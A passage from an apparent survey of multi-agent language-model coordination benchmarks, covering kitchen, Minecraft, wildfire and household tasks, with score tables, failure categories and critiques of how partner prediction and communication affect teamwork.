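| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |
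| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 1.5 |

The four strongest models scored above the 15 to 18 points of the best 2025 models, even though Chirra and colleagues give zero for any game in which the team loses its last life. Their instructions also asked for programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, rather than for the highest score in self-play. Scores were only slightly lower with larger teams. With the rules only, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 20.2 points with three players and 19.0 with five.

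These scores do not show that the newer models would track a game better turn by turn. A program stores hints in variables and updates them exactly, so during play the model doesn't have to do the bookkeeping that lowered o4-mini's score by almost 4 points. When it writes the program, however, the model must anticipate what a player will need to remember and how to read each hint.

The written conventions helped two of the strongest models and hurt all three of the weakest, much as the richer scaffold hurt non-reasoning models in the earlier study. They also made finesses far more common. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of the positions that allowed a finesse when the model had only the rules, and in 43% when it also had the conventions. With the conventions, the team completed the finesse in 32% of these positions, compared with 48% for a program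 that human enthusiasts wrote to follow the same conventions.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning still score higher in two-player self-play, at 24.1 to 24.5. Chirra and colleagues suspect that beliefs that depend on a long history of play are hard to write as code. A neural network with learnt memory reached 24.3 when they trained it in self-play and also rewarded it for choosing the same moves as a model's program.

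## Kitchen, Minecraft and wildfire games: scores and logged failures

Players in kitchen, Minecraft and wildfire games must navigate and handle objects, so a team can fail in many more ways than by misreading a hint, as in Hanabi. Several benchmarks therefore score whole games and trace failures using logs of what each player saw, said and tried to do.

### A recipe that only one cook has

Collab-Overcooked, by Sun and colleagues, splits a kitchen between two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob has the recipe and must ask Alice for the ingredients. He makes each request both as an ordinary sentence and as a list of commands for Alice, such as picking up a bell pepper and putting it on the counter. The commands have a fixed format, so code can score them.

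Sun and colleagues measure requests for help and responses to them separately. Whenever the recipe requires help, code adds the requested actions to those Alice has already carried out and checks whether the result matches the reference sequences more closely. "Initiating capability" is the share of required requests that pass this test. "Responding capability" applies the same test to the actions Alice then plans.

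A team must finish a dish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. Each model played 50 games per level. The table gives success rates (%) for four of the ten models, with the number of collaborative actions at each level in brackets.

| Model | Level 1 (2) | Level 2 (5) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (9) | Level 5 (12) | Level 6 (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
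| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All ten models date from 2024, so these scores are for an earlier generation. At levels 5 and 6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed one to three of 50 games, too few to rank them.

The extra chances for mistakes in longer recipes account for only part of the fall. Suppose GPT-4o got each collaborative action right independently with probability *p*. It scored 94% at level 1, which takes two actions, so *p* would be √0.94, or about 0.97. With the same *p*, it would score 86% at level 2, as it did, and 59% at level 6, where it actually scored 4%. Each action must therefore have become less reliable, or slower, as the recipes grew. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the fall for every model, since allowing twice the shortest time did little to help Llama 3.1 70B with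 the harder dishes.

Ten volunteers, playing in five pairs, played almost perfectly at every level. They received the same information as the models, but in a more readable layout. Each pair played 12 games and may have improved with practice, but their lead over the models at level 6 is far too large for that to be a likely explanation.

### Asking for help and answering

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters answered requests better than they made them. This is partly because a correct request already contains the commands Alice needs, so she can answer well by copying them. To make the request, Bob has to compare the recipe with the state of the kitchen and work out what comes next.

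To see when requests go wrong, Sun and colleagues took situations from the logs of level 3 games and gave them to four models again. In each situation, Bob had to request one of five consecutive actions in the recipe: pick up the ingredient, put it on the board or in the blender, cut or stir it, pick up the result, and put that on the counter. They used five situations for each action and ran each model 20 times on every situation.

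All four models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. The researchers sorted the wrong requests by hand into premature (belonging later in the recipe), repeated (belonging earlier) and irrelevant ones. They break down the errors of only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For both, premature and repeated requests became more common as the recipe went on, especially for Llama.

Two changes to the recipe help explain the decline. In the original, one line ("Cut a pumpkin into slices") covers all five actions, so Bob has to decompose it himself. When the researchers gave each action its own line, the models improved, but their accuracy still fell from the first action to the last, so difficulty with decomposition is only part of the problem. When the researchers then moved the line for the required action to the top of the recipe, accuracy rose considerably and most of the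 decline disappeared.

The models could evidently produce the later requests but had trouble working out which step of the recipe they had reached. Sun and colleagues suggest that pretraining favours the early items in a sequence and that the models track long chains of actions poorly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and a model that always requested whatever was on the top line would also have passed the last test. That habit can't explain all the errors, though, because such a model would repeat the first request and never skip ahead.

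### Newer models in kitchens they have to see

For *DUOCOOK*, Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026) built 20 kitchens and tested more recent models in them. A single model controls both cooks through separate calls. It sees the whole kitchen from above, in an image with labelled grid squares. The accompanying text lists the orders, what the cook is holding and what the other cook is doing, but not where anything is or what the pots contain. The model replies with an operation and a target square, and the game engine walks the cook there. The game pauses while the model reasons.

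Each game lasts 4,000 steps and has four orders. The table compares five models with a scripted player that reads the true positions of all the equipment and follows fixed priorities. A command is valid if the operation is possible and the target is within one square of the right place.

| Player | Orders completed (%) | Valid commands (%) | Failed actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0 | 84.7 | 19 |
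| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8 | 75.6 | 27 |
| Scripted player | 21.3 | – | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5 | 55.1 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8 | 70.6 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5 | 49.7 | 53 |

It is unclear how much higher the scores could go. The fourth order arrives with only 1,000 steps left, and no player completed all four in any game. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. Each model played each kitchen only once with these settings, so small differences between their scores mean little.

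Invalid commands explain only some of the failures. Claude Opus 5 issued valid commands more often than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders. The scripted player doesn't have to find anything in the image, yet it left almost 80% of orders unfinished. Its lowest priority is passing items over the counter, and it completed 8% of orders in the three kitchens where neither cook can finish a dish alone. GPT-6 Astra completed 58% in those kitchens, so for that model at least, handing items over wasn't the main difficulty.

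Jiao and colleagues also tested a shared notebook in which the cooks recorded what they had seen. The notebook had no reliable effect for any of the five models. Over all 20 kitchens, Claude Opus 5 completed 7 orders with it and 3 without, while GPT-6 Astra completed 28 with it and 31 without. Cutting the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440 lowered GPT-6 Astra's total from 31 orders to 21 but made little difference to three other models.

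These results measure how well a model schedules tasks and reads an image. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model can infer an unfamiliar partner's plan, because the same model controls both cooks and the usual prompt includes what the other cook is doing.

### Missing tools and missing teammates

In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) measure cooperation during the game as well as the final score. Several of them also built DAMCS, and one of their two games is a new version of DAMCS's multiplayer Crafter, with rules that force players to work together. One player can collect wood or stone, but coal takes two players, and iron and diamonds take three. They must all stand next to the resource, have the right pickaxe and collect in the same step. The team gets 1 point for wood, 10 for stone, 25 for coal or iron and 80 for a diamond.

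Every attempt to collect something therefore also tests cooperation. Code checks whether the players had the necessary tools, whether enough players were close by, and whether they acted together. For each condition, it records a shortfall from 0 (fully met) to 1 (not met at all) and averages this over all attempts. The game also has a real-time limit, so long discussions leave fewer steps for play.

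The table gives averages over five games with three players. The players either sent no messages, followed a leader, or spoke one after another before acting.

| Model and communication | Score | Steps played | Shortfall in tools | Shortfall in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no messages | 809 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, leader | 267 | 68 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, speaking in turn | 182 | 54 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
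| GPT-5.4-mini, no messages | 147 | 117 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, leader | 39 | 88 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, speaking in turn | 29 | 62 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 scored three times as much without messages as with a leader. Lost time is an obvious reason, because a team that stops early never reaches the most valuable resources. However, scores varied a lot between games, and the average of 809 had a standard deviation of 406. Messages also didn't always lower scores. With six players, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 142 with a leader and 87 without messages.

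The shortfalls suggest that the two models had different problems. Judging by the logs, GPT-5.4-mini as leader assigned resources that the workers lacked the tools to collect, and the workers tried to collect them anyway. GPT-5.4 made this mistake less often but did worse at getting everyone to the right place. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at meeting up, because the shortfall per attempt depends on which resources a team tries to collect. GPT-5.4-mini spent much of its time on wood, which a player can collect alone, so its teams had fewer occasions to be short of a teammate. Six GPT-5.4 players who spoke in turn had no shortfall in tools but scored only 35 points.

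The same checks can guide play. Before the players act, the COOP²-Repair method predicts whether their plans will meet the conditions. If not, it starts a conversation between the players concerned and shows them which condition is likely to fail. Yang and colleagues report that this improved task success in both of their games but required more messages and decision time. In one game they trace in detail, three GPT-5.4-mini players kept gathering wood until the first such conversation, then switched to making tools and later collected stone and coal.

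### Deadlines in Minecraft

*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TickingCollabBench, a set of 634 tasks in which a good plan can fail because it comes too late. The tasks are of three kinds: players have to build a shelter before a flood or avalanche reaches them, mine blocks that soon vanish, or defeat a boss monster that keeps summoning helpers. The players differ in speed, tools, weapons or health, and each sees only what is within its own range.

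The researchers ran every task both in paused play, where the game stops while a model is reasoning, and in real-time play, where it continues. Either one model planned for the whole team, or each player planned for itself and negotiated by message under a protocol inspired by MineCollab, another Minecraft benchmark. The table gives GPT-5.1's success rates (%).

| Task | One planner, paused | One planner, real time | Separate planners, paused | Separate planners, real time | Scheduler with full information |
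|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42 | 15 | 24 | 2 | 91 |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 80 |
| Defeat a boss | 28 | 6 | 40 | 3 | 59 |

A call to the model took about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that a team had an average of 44 seconds before failure became irreversible in the shelter task, 33 in the mining task and 25 in the boss task. This was enough time for one or two decisions, so the low real-time scores are weak evidence of the quality of GPT-5.1's plans. Faster models might do much better with the same plans.

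The paused scores are a better guide to planning, but they should be compared with the scheduler's scores in the last column rather than with 100%. The scheduler follows hand-written rules and receives the true state of the game, such as where a flood will start or where new blocks have appeared, yet it won only 59% of the boss fights. GPT-5.1 won 28%. The gap between them combines the effects of missing information and worse planning, which the experiment can't separate.

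Yi and colleagues also used the logs of real-time play to divide each player's time into planning, acting and standing idle. When a single planner directed the whole team, players stood idle while the model reasoned, and those who finished early had to wait for the rest before getting new orders. Players who planned separately had no such bottleneck but spent more time negotiating. Larger teams did better at mining and fighting but tended to do worse at building shelters, because every player had to survive and a bigger team needed a bigger shelter.

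### Teams that did worse than nobody

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) combines most of these difficulties and has larger teams. It simulates fires that spread according to slope, wind, vegetation and moisture. Firefighters can cut trees, spray water and rescue people. Bulldozers clear vegetation quickly, drones search for fires and helicopters carry crews. The tasks range from cutting marked trees to finding and fighting a fire while rescuing civilians on a 200-by-200-cell map.

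The study compared four ways of organising a team, all using GPT-4o. CoELA, the household system described earlier, has no leader. Neither does Embodied, whose players take turns talking before they act. CAMON has a leader, but the role can pass from one player to another. HMAS-2 has a central planner that revises its proposals after hearing from the players. Code and further calls to a language model turned each player's view into text and its written decisions into moves.

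The systems did well on simple tasks in the wildfire game. With three firefighters and 18 marked trees, CAMON cut all 18 and CoELA cut 14. With ten firefighters and 75 trees, CAMON cut 72 on average, while the other systems cut between 50 and 58. But when the players had to search for civilians before rescuing them, no system saved anyone.

In the fire-fighting tasks, the team loses one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each player lost. When eight firefighters had to put out a fire at a known location, the four systems scored between −593 and −636. Doing nothing, which put nobody in danger, scored −520. If the fire destroyed as many trees either way, the teams lost about four to six of their eight firefighters. When the teams first had to find the fire, all four systems scored the same as doing nothing, which suggests that they never affected the fire.

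Hyun and colleagues try to trace these results to particular abilities. They label each task with the behaviours it is meant to require, such as dividing work, sharing observations or adapting a plan, and then average a system's normalised scores over all the tasks with the same label. Across the four systems, these averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for adapting plans and from 0.28 to 0.45 for dividing work. The averages show which groups of tasks went badly but not which behaviour failed, so the reasons have to be found in the logs. For example, one fire-fighting task has six labels, so a team that fails it because it never finds the fire also gets a lower score for dividing work.

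### Bigger maps

*When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) varies only the size of the map, whereas the benchmarks so far change many things from one task to the next. Three players have 100 rounds to find and defuse five bombs in a building. Every turn, each player receives the full layout of rooms and corridors as text, but learns about a bomb only by visiting its room or reading a teammate's message.

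Teams of o4-mini players scored the maximum of 90 points in buildings of 5, 8 and 16 rooms, and needed 13 to 20 rounds. With 53 rooms, they averaged 83 points in 79 rounds. With 100 rooms, they used all 100 rounds and averaged 20 points. About 90% of their actions were still valid, so badly formed commands can't explain the drop in score. Such commands could explain the drop for Llama 3.1 70B, whose share of valid actions fell from 63% with 5 rooms to 13% with 53.

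Gama and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models struggle to plan routes when the map description is long. That is plausible, but a bigger building also takes longer to search and makes players walk further to help a teammate, and the limit stayed at 100 rounds. Testing an ordinary route planner with the same views and limit would show how much of the drop in scores comes from the models.

### Which stage failed

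The logged failures can be sorted into four stages of play: decomposition, assignment, tracking and execution. An undelivered soup lowers the score by the same amount whether Bob forgot a step (decomposition), gave it to the wrong cook (assignment), lost his place in the recipe (tracking) or mistyped a command (execution).

Decomposition fails when a player leaves out a necessary step, adds a wrong one or chooses an order that the game doesn't allow. In one Collab-Overcooked game, Bob, played by DeepSeek-V3, asked Alice to cut the eggplant she was holding and put it on the counter, but he didn't tell her to place it on the chopping board first. Alice copied his list and the commands failed. Sun and colleagues found the error by comparing his request with the steps the dish requires. Yang and colleagues come closest to counting such failures. They calculate a shortfall in tools by rule, which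 ranged from 0 to 0.57 in Crafter, depending on the model, team size and form of communication. The shortfall isn't a pure measure of decomposition, because a player may lack a pickaxe that a teammate has.

In an assignment failure, the steps are right but the wrong player does one of them, or several players do the same one. In a wildfire game, a CAMON leader planning a firebreak (a strip cleared of trees to stop the fire) sent several players to cut the same tree. The leader had also failed to divide the firebreak into separate parts, so this is partly a decomposition failure. Hyun and colleagues identified the pattern in recorded games but do not report how often it occurred. Leaderless teams also cut the same trees twice, much as players in household tasks duplicate each other's work.

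A tracking failure occurs when a player is wrong about the state of the world or how far the task has progressed. In the wildfire games, teams often stuck to their plan after the fire had crossed a line they meant to hold, and many players died as a result. This too is a description from the logs, without a count. The premature and repeated requests in Collab-Overcooked are also tracking failures, which the researchers counted by sorting the wrong answers by hand.

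Execution failures are the easiest to count because the game rejects the command. In another Collab-Overcooked game, Bob correctly asked for a cauliflower, and Alice planned the right steps but wrote "dispenser" where the game expected "ingredient_dispenser". The first command failed, so none of the others could work. In the DuoCook kitchens, between 15% and 50% of commands were invalid, depending on the model. These include operations that were impossible at the time, some of which were probably planning errors. Correct commands that arrive too late, as in real-time Minecraft, are also execution failures, but counting only invalid commands would miss them.

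### How far to trust the labels

A program that checks commands against the game's rules gives the same answer every time. The other labels require a judgement about what the player should have done, and people may disagree. Sun and colleagues report no measure of agreement for their hand-sorted errors. The headings of two of their printed examples are also swapped, so a successful answer appears under "failed responding".

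The usual check is to have two people label the same failures independently and to correct their agreement for chance. Suppose each attributes 70% of failures to tracking and the rest to something else. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they actually agree on 70% of failures, they achieve only (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, of the possible improvement over chance.

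A language model could label far more logs than people can, but its labels also need to be compared with human labels. This comparison is especially important when a model grades its own play, as o4-mini did with its Hanabi notes.

Labellers need a rule for errors that lead to other errors. In the eggplant game, Sun and colleagues count both the request and the answer as failures, although Alice only copied Bob's mistake. In a similar game with a pumpkin, Bob again forgot the chopping board, but Alice noticed and added the missing step. The pumpkin got cut, so labels based only on failed tasks would have missed Bob's error.

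Changing one part of the game and playing again can test a suspected cause of failure. With one planner, pausing the clock raised GPT-5.1's success at mining from 5% to 62%, which is much stronger evidence that delay caused those failures than a label in a log. The wildfire games would allow a similar test. If code stopped two firefighters from choosing the same tree, the change in score would show how much the duplication had lowered the score.

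## Experiments that vary what a player knows about its partner

Logs from whole games can contain signs that players got in each other's way, but they don't show whether better information about the partner would have helped. In October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues tested whether it would by separately switching three kinds of partner information on and off in PARTNR's simulated homes. One copy of a language model planned for the robot and another copy planned for the simulated human, and the two players never sent each other messages.

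### Three switches

- Seeing the partner: while the players are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". When they are apart, the description is only "Acting in another room".
- Sharing object knowledge: while the players are in the same room, code synchronises their records of where objects are and what state they are in.
- Predicting: whenever a player plans, it must name its partner's next high-level action before choosing its own.

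Each of the three switches can be on or off, which gives eight settings. The researchers ran every setting with four models on the same 1,000 tasks, for a total of 32 runs. For each switch, there are therefore 16 pairs of runs (four models times four settings of the other two switches) that differ only in that switch.

The first two switches also change how a player updates its record of the world. With both off, Alice updates her graph only from her own field of view. If she can see her partner's activity, she also updates it from Bob's field of view while they share a room. The update becomes *U*(*g*, *p*ₐ ∪ *p*ᵦ) instead of *U*(*g*, *p*ₐ), where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the objects that Alice and Bob can see. Part of the effect of this switch may therefore come from the extra information about objects.

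Sharing object knowledge covers everything that either player has recorded since the start. Suppose Alice saw a cup on the bedroom table and Bob later put it in a cabinet. When they meet in the kitchen, both graphs place the cup in the cabinet. The code reads the true position from the simulator, but this gives the same result as keeping the newer of the two records, because only the players move objects and each records its own moves. Alice's graph doesn't show that the change came from Bob. The exchange is instant and error-free, so it sets an upper limit on what players could gain by telling each other the same facts.

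### Seeing the partner and sharing object knowledge

The table gives extraneous effort (the share of wasted actions), then the average number of simulation steps. Prediction was turned off in all these runs.

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.3% / 4,214 | 39.4% / 3,056 | 44.3% / 4,118 | 38.2% / 3,857 |
| Partner's activity | 58.5% / 4,022 | 36.5% / 3,425 | 33.0% / 3,193 | 28.1% / 3,112 |
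| Object knowledge | 69.6% / 4,914 | 43.0% / 3,041 | 38.2% / 3,081 | 34.8% / 2,951 |
| Both | 58.5% / 3,781 | 36.5% / 3,095 | 33.3% / 2,911 | 27.5% / 2,794 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Sharing object knowledge shortened the tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, presumably because the players needed to search less. For these two models, either kind of information alone saved nearly as much time as both together.

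Success rates hardly changed across the four settings, staying within 2 percentage points for the three stronger models. Each setting had only one run, and the standard error of a single success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 points, so such differences could easily be due to chance, while effects that recur across models are more trustworthy.

Extraneous effort includes more than duplicated work, since a player can also waste an action by putting a cup on the wrong table. To see how much of the waste came from missing information, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models the true position of every object at all times. The tasks took 43% fewer steps, but extraneous effort fell only from 39.4% to 35.6% for the larger model and from 62.3% to 60.0% for the smaller one. The researchers conclude that most of the waste is a failure of coordination, but ordinary planning mistakes would also persist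 with perfect information. A better indication of the role of coordination is that extraneous effort fell by a further 4 to 5 points when players with this information could also see their partner's activity.

Goel and colleagues directly measured duplication, the rate at which both players pursued the same job, in their burrito kitchen. ProAgent's rate was 30% in the open and ring layouts and 41% in Forced Coordination. BayesBeliefAgent, which interrupts its plan when the partner does something unexpected, had lower rates of 15% in the open layout, 23% in the ring layout and 37% in Forced Coordination. Both agents could watch the partner throughout, so seeing the partner doesn't by itself prevent duplication.

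### Why shared knowledge hurt the smallest model

Llama 3.1 8B performed worst of the eight settings when it had object knowledge but no information about its partner's activity. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, and it wasted almost 70% of its effort. With both kinds of information, it succeeded in 62.3% of tasks.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell who had made the changes in its record. If a plate appears on the kitchen counter in Alice's graph, she may go and fetch it, not realising that Bob put it there and is about to use it. The larger Llama also wasted more effort in this setting, though it succeeded as often as before. Telling the smaller model to predict its partner's next action brought its extraneous effort back down to 62.7%, perhaps because the prediction made it connect the objects with Bob.

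The result of the experiment with full information does not fit this explanation well. The same small model also received unexplained changes and no description of its partner in that experiment, yet it succeeded in 64.7% of tasks. Information without a source is evidently not harmful in every form. The harm may come from records that change in bursts, whenever the players meet. The drop of 6.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it is about three times the standard error of a difference between two runs. The researchers recommend labelling each shared fact with the player who supplied it, which would test their explanation, but they did not try this.

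### How well the models predicted their partners

When a model makes its prediction, the partner is usually in the middle of an action. Suppose Bob is carrying a cup to the table and Alice predicts "navigate to the table". Lenient scoring accepts this because it matches Bob's current action, while strict scoring accepts only his next action, placing the cup. Under both, the prediction must name a cup, but it can be the wrong one. Once the partner has finished, the only correct prediction is "done".

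The table shows how often the robot predicted the right type of action (%).

| Model | Lenient, no partner information | Lenient, both kinds | Strict, no partner information | Strict, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 37.9 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 55.5 | 27.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0 | 52.4 | 23.1 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9 | 49.0 | 18.7 | 31.5 |

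Across all settings and both players, strict scoring lowered accuracy by more than a third. Much of the apparent anticipation under lenient scoring is recognition of what the partner is already doing. Even when a model got the type of action right, it named all the objects and places correctly only about half the time.

Gemini predicted its partner at least as well from shared object knowledge alone as from seeing what the partner was doing. The researchers suggest that a player with the same information as its partner can predict the partner by working out what it would do in the same position. This method should work best when both players are copies of one model, as they were here, and less well with an unfamiliar partner.

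The instruction to predict also made the models write about their partners far more often. They mentioned the partner in 10 to 53% of planning steps without the instruction, depending on the model and setting, and in 55 to 100% with it. DeepSeek mentioned its partner in nearly every step, although its robot made the least accurate predictions when it had no partner information. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands its partner.

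### Why prediction lowered success

The table gives success rates (%) without and with the instruction to predict.

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Partner's activity | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
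| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. In the other, success rose by an amount small enough to be chance. The comparisons reuse the same models and tasks, so they are not independent, but all four models did worse on average with prediction. Prediction also lowered success in all four comparisons with full information, so being unable to see the partner can't be the only cause.

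Szlatincsán and colleagues think players commit too early. Suppose Alice predicts that Bob will take the last plate to the kitchen. She treats the plate as "already handled" and turns to something else. If Bob goes for a cup instead, nobody moves the plate. If the researchers are right, players who predict should leave more tasks undone and duplicate less work. Extraneous effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which they take as a sign that players yielded to each other more.

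That support is weaker than it looks, partly because the results differ by model. Extraneous effort fell in all eight comparisons with Gemini and DeepSeek but in only three of the eight with the Llama models. With the larger Llama, it rose in three of four settings, and success fell in all four. Extraneous effort is also measured as a share of all actions, so it can fall even if the number of wasted actions grows. This may have happened when DeepSeek's players had no partner information. Prediction raised the number of planning steps per task from 26.6 to 35.5, while the share of wasted actions fell from 38.2% to 35.0%.

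In every run, failed tasks had met on average only 38 to 53% of their conditions, and prediction raised that average in just half of the comparisons. This casts further doubt on the idea that players typically overlooked one plate, because most of the additional failures should then have met nearly all their conditions. The results would fit better if players left several subtasks to each other or stopped early.

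DeepSeek's results best support the researchers' explanation that players act on their predictions and that bad predictions cause the loss in success. More information about the partner raised the DeepSeek robot's lenient accuracy from 28% to 49%, and the loss shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models did not follow it in these runs.

A simpler explanation for some of the loss may be that players had less room to plan. A player could write at most 250 tokens (word fragments) per planning step, and the prediction had to fit within that limit along with the reasoning about both players. The prompt also grew, because it now described the partner's possible actions. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving players the partner's true next action in place of their own prediction. If success still fell, bad predictions would not be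 the reason.

Other studies report that reasoning about the partner helps. ProAgent's guesses about its teammate, DTPAgent's predictions and Bayesian inference all improved play in kitchen games. In *LLM-Coordination*, GPT-4-turbo played a game in which two players repair generators to open an exit while an adversary hunts them. It succeeded in five of six trials (0.83) when it first interpreted its partner's actions or position, and in three of six (0.50) when it did not. Each set of six trials covered two scenarios, with three trials of each, so the difference could easily be chance. The tasks also differed, since GPT-4-turbo had to infer what its partner was doing or needed at that moment, while the household players had to forecast a specific action.

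None of the four household models was among the strongest available in October 2026, and a model that predicts its partner better might lose less from using predictions, or even gain. With full information, the larger Llama correctly predicted its partner's next type of action about 45% of the time under strict scoring when it could not see the partner's activity, and using predictions lowered its success by only 1.6 points. The players also used oracle skills, whereas a real robot partner may drop a plate, which would make predictions riskier to rely on.

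### The robot that finishes first

The robot completed 52 to 61% of the subtasks in every run, and it picked up its first object before the simulated human did in 28 of the 32 runs. It also tended to finish first. In 25 runs, the simulated human did a larger share of its planning after its partner had stopped than the robot did.

The likely reason is that only the human can clean, fill and pour things or switch them on and off. These jobs often come last in a task. For example, a kettle has to reach the counter before the human can fill it there, so the robot can do its part and stop while the human still has work left.

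Partner information mainly shortened the period when the human was still working after the robot had finished. With Gemini, this period made up 36% of the human's planning steps when the players had no partner information and 21% when they had both kinds. The division of work barely changed. Because a task lasts until the slower player is done, the shorter period helps explain why partner information saved time without raising success much.

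Part of the delay came from searching for objects. With full information, the gap between the players' shares of late planning halved for the larger Llama and slightly reversed for the smaller one. The prompts also described the human as giving the task and the robot as receiving it, which may have influenced their roles. Because the "human" is a language model, the experiment can't show how long a person would be left working alone, but it does show that the number of subtasks a robot completes can overstate how much it relieves its partner.

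### Answering questions about a partner and acting on the answers

Models fail to use even correct beliefs about other people. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

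GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. The last score is below 50%, which suggests a systematic error. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, even though the neighbour can't see it.

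Much of the gap closed when the prompt included the model's own answer about what the person knows. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, and did not help Llama 3.1 405B.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used the same stories with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the household experiment. The model was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time but about their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on how a study runs the test. It also depends on the questions. Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points with another set of stories, and with a third, Qwen2.5-7B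 did 7.3 points better on the questions that required it to apply its understanding.

A reminder about another person's mind helps in these stories, while a prediction about the partner hurts in the household tasks. One difference is accuracy. The reminder repeats an answer that is nearly always right, whereas household players without full information predicted the next type of action correctly about one time in three at best. Another difference is that the model in the stories answers questions about a bystander and never has to choose an action of its own.

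*LLM-Coordination* takes 66 situations from Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games, and asks models three questions about each, covering the state of the game, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next move. The models, from 2024 or earlier, did best on the state of the game, worse on the partner and worst on the next move, where some scored below chance. They were often wrong about the partner too, so these results don't show whether they chose bad moves because of wrong beliefs or despite correct ones.

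The burrito kitchen better isolates how an agent uses what it knows about its partner, because Goel and colleagues counted only decisions at which the agent had correctly identified its partner's job. In the open kitchen, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job about twice as often as BayesBeliefAgent. The difference was smaller in the ring (38% of these cases for ProAgent and 28% for BayesBeliefAgent) and in Forced Coordination (47% and 42%). When the partner's actions contradicted the agent's guess in the open kitchen, ProAgent moved to a suitable job within three steps 39% of the time, compared with 66% for BayesBeliefAgent. Interrupting an outdated plan thus reduced unsuitable choices, though only slightly in Forced Coordination.

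*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites a starker result from EnactToM, a benchmark of cooperative tasks in simulated environments. Leading models could report what their partners believed but scored 0% on the benchmark's hard tasks. The score doesn't show which step failed, and the cause might have been unrelated to the partner.

Ishfaq and Melo's own work suggests that many coordination failures have causes other than a poor model of the partner. They examined 242 logs, mostly from teams of language models that write software, which earlier researchers had labelled as misalignment between agents. Only 39 contained both a clear case of one agent overlooking what another knew or intended and enough evidence to say what it should have done instead. Many of the others involved repetitive loops or conflicting settings, which a better partner model would not have fixed.

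## Experiments that vary communication between players

In the household experiment of Szlatincsán and colleagues, code copied what each player knew about objects to the other instantly and without errors. More can go wrong with real messages, because the sender has to notice that a fact is worth sending, choose who needs it and put it into words, and the receiver has to act on it sensibly. In theory, a message is worth sending only if it is likely enough to change what the receiver does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary whether players can talk, whom they can reach, what form their messages take and how much they have to tell each other.

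### Adding memory, then messages

Chu and colleagues built up the scaffold for their resource-gathering grid world one step at a time:

- With neither memory nor messages, each agent acts on what it can see at the moment.
- With memory, it also keeps a map of the resources and warehouses it has seen, with the round in which it saw them.
- With random messages, code picks a teammate within range and the model writes to that teammate.
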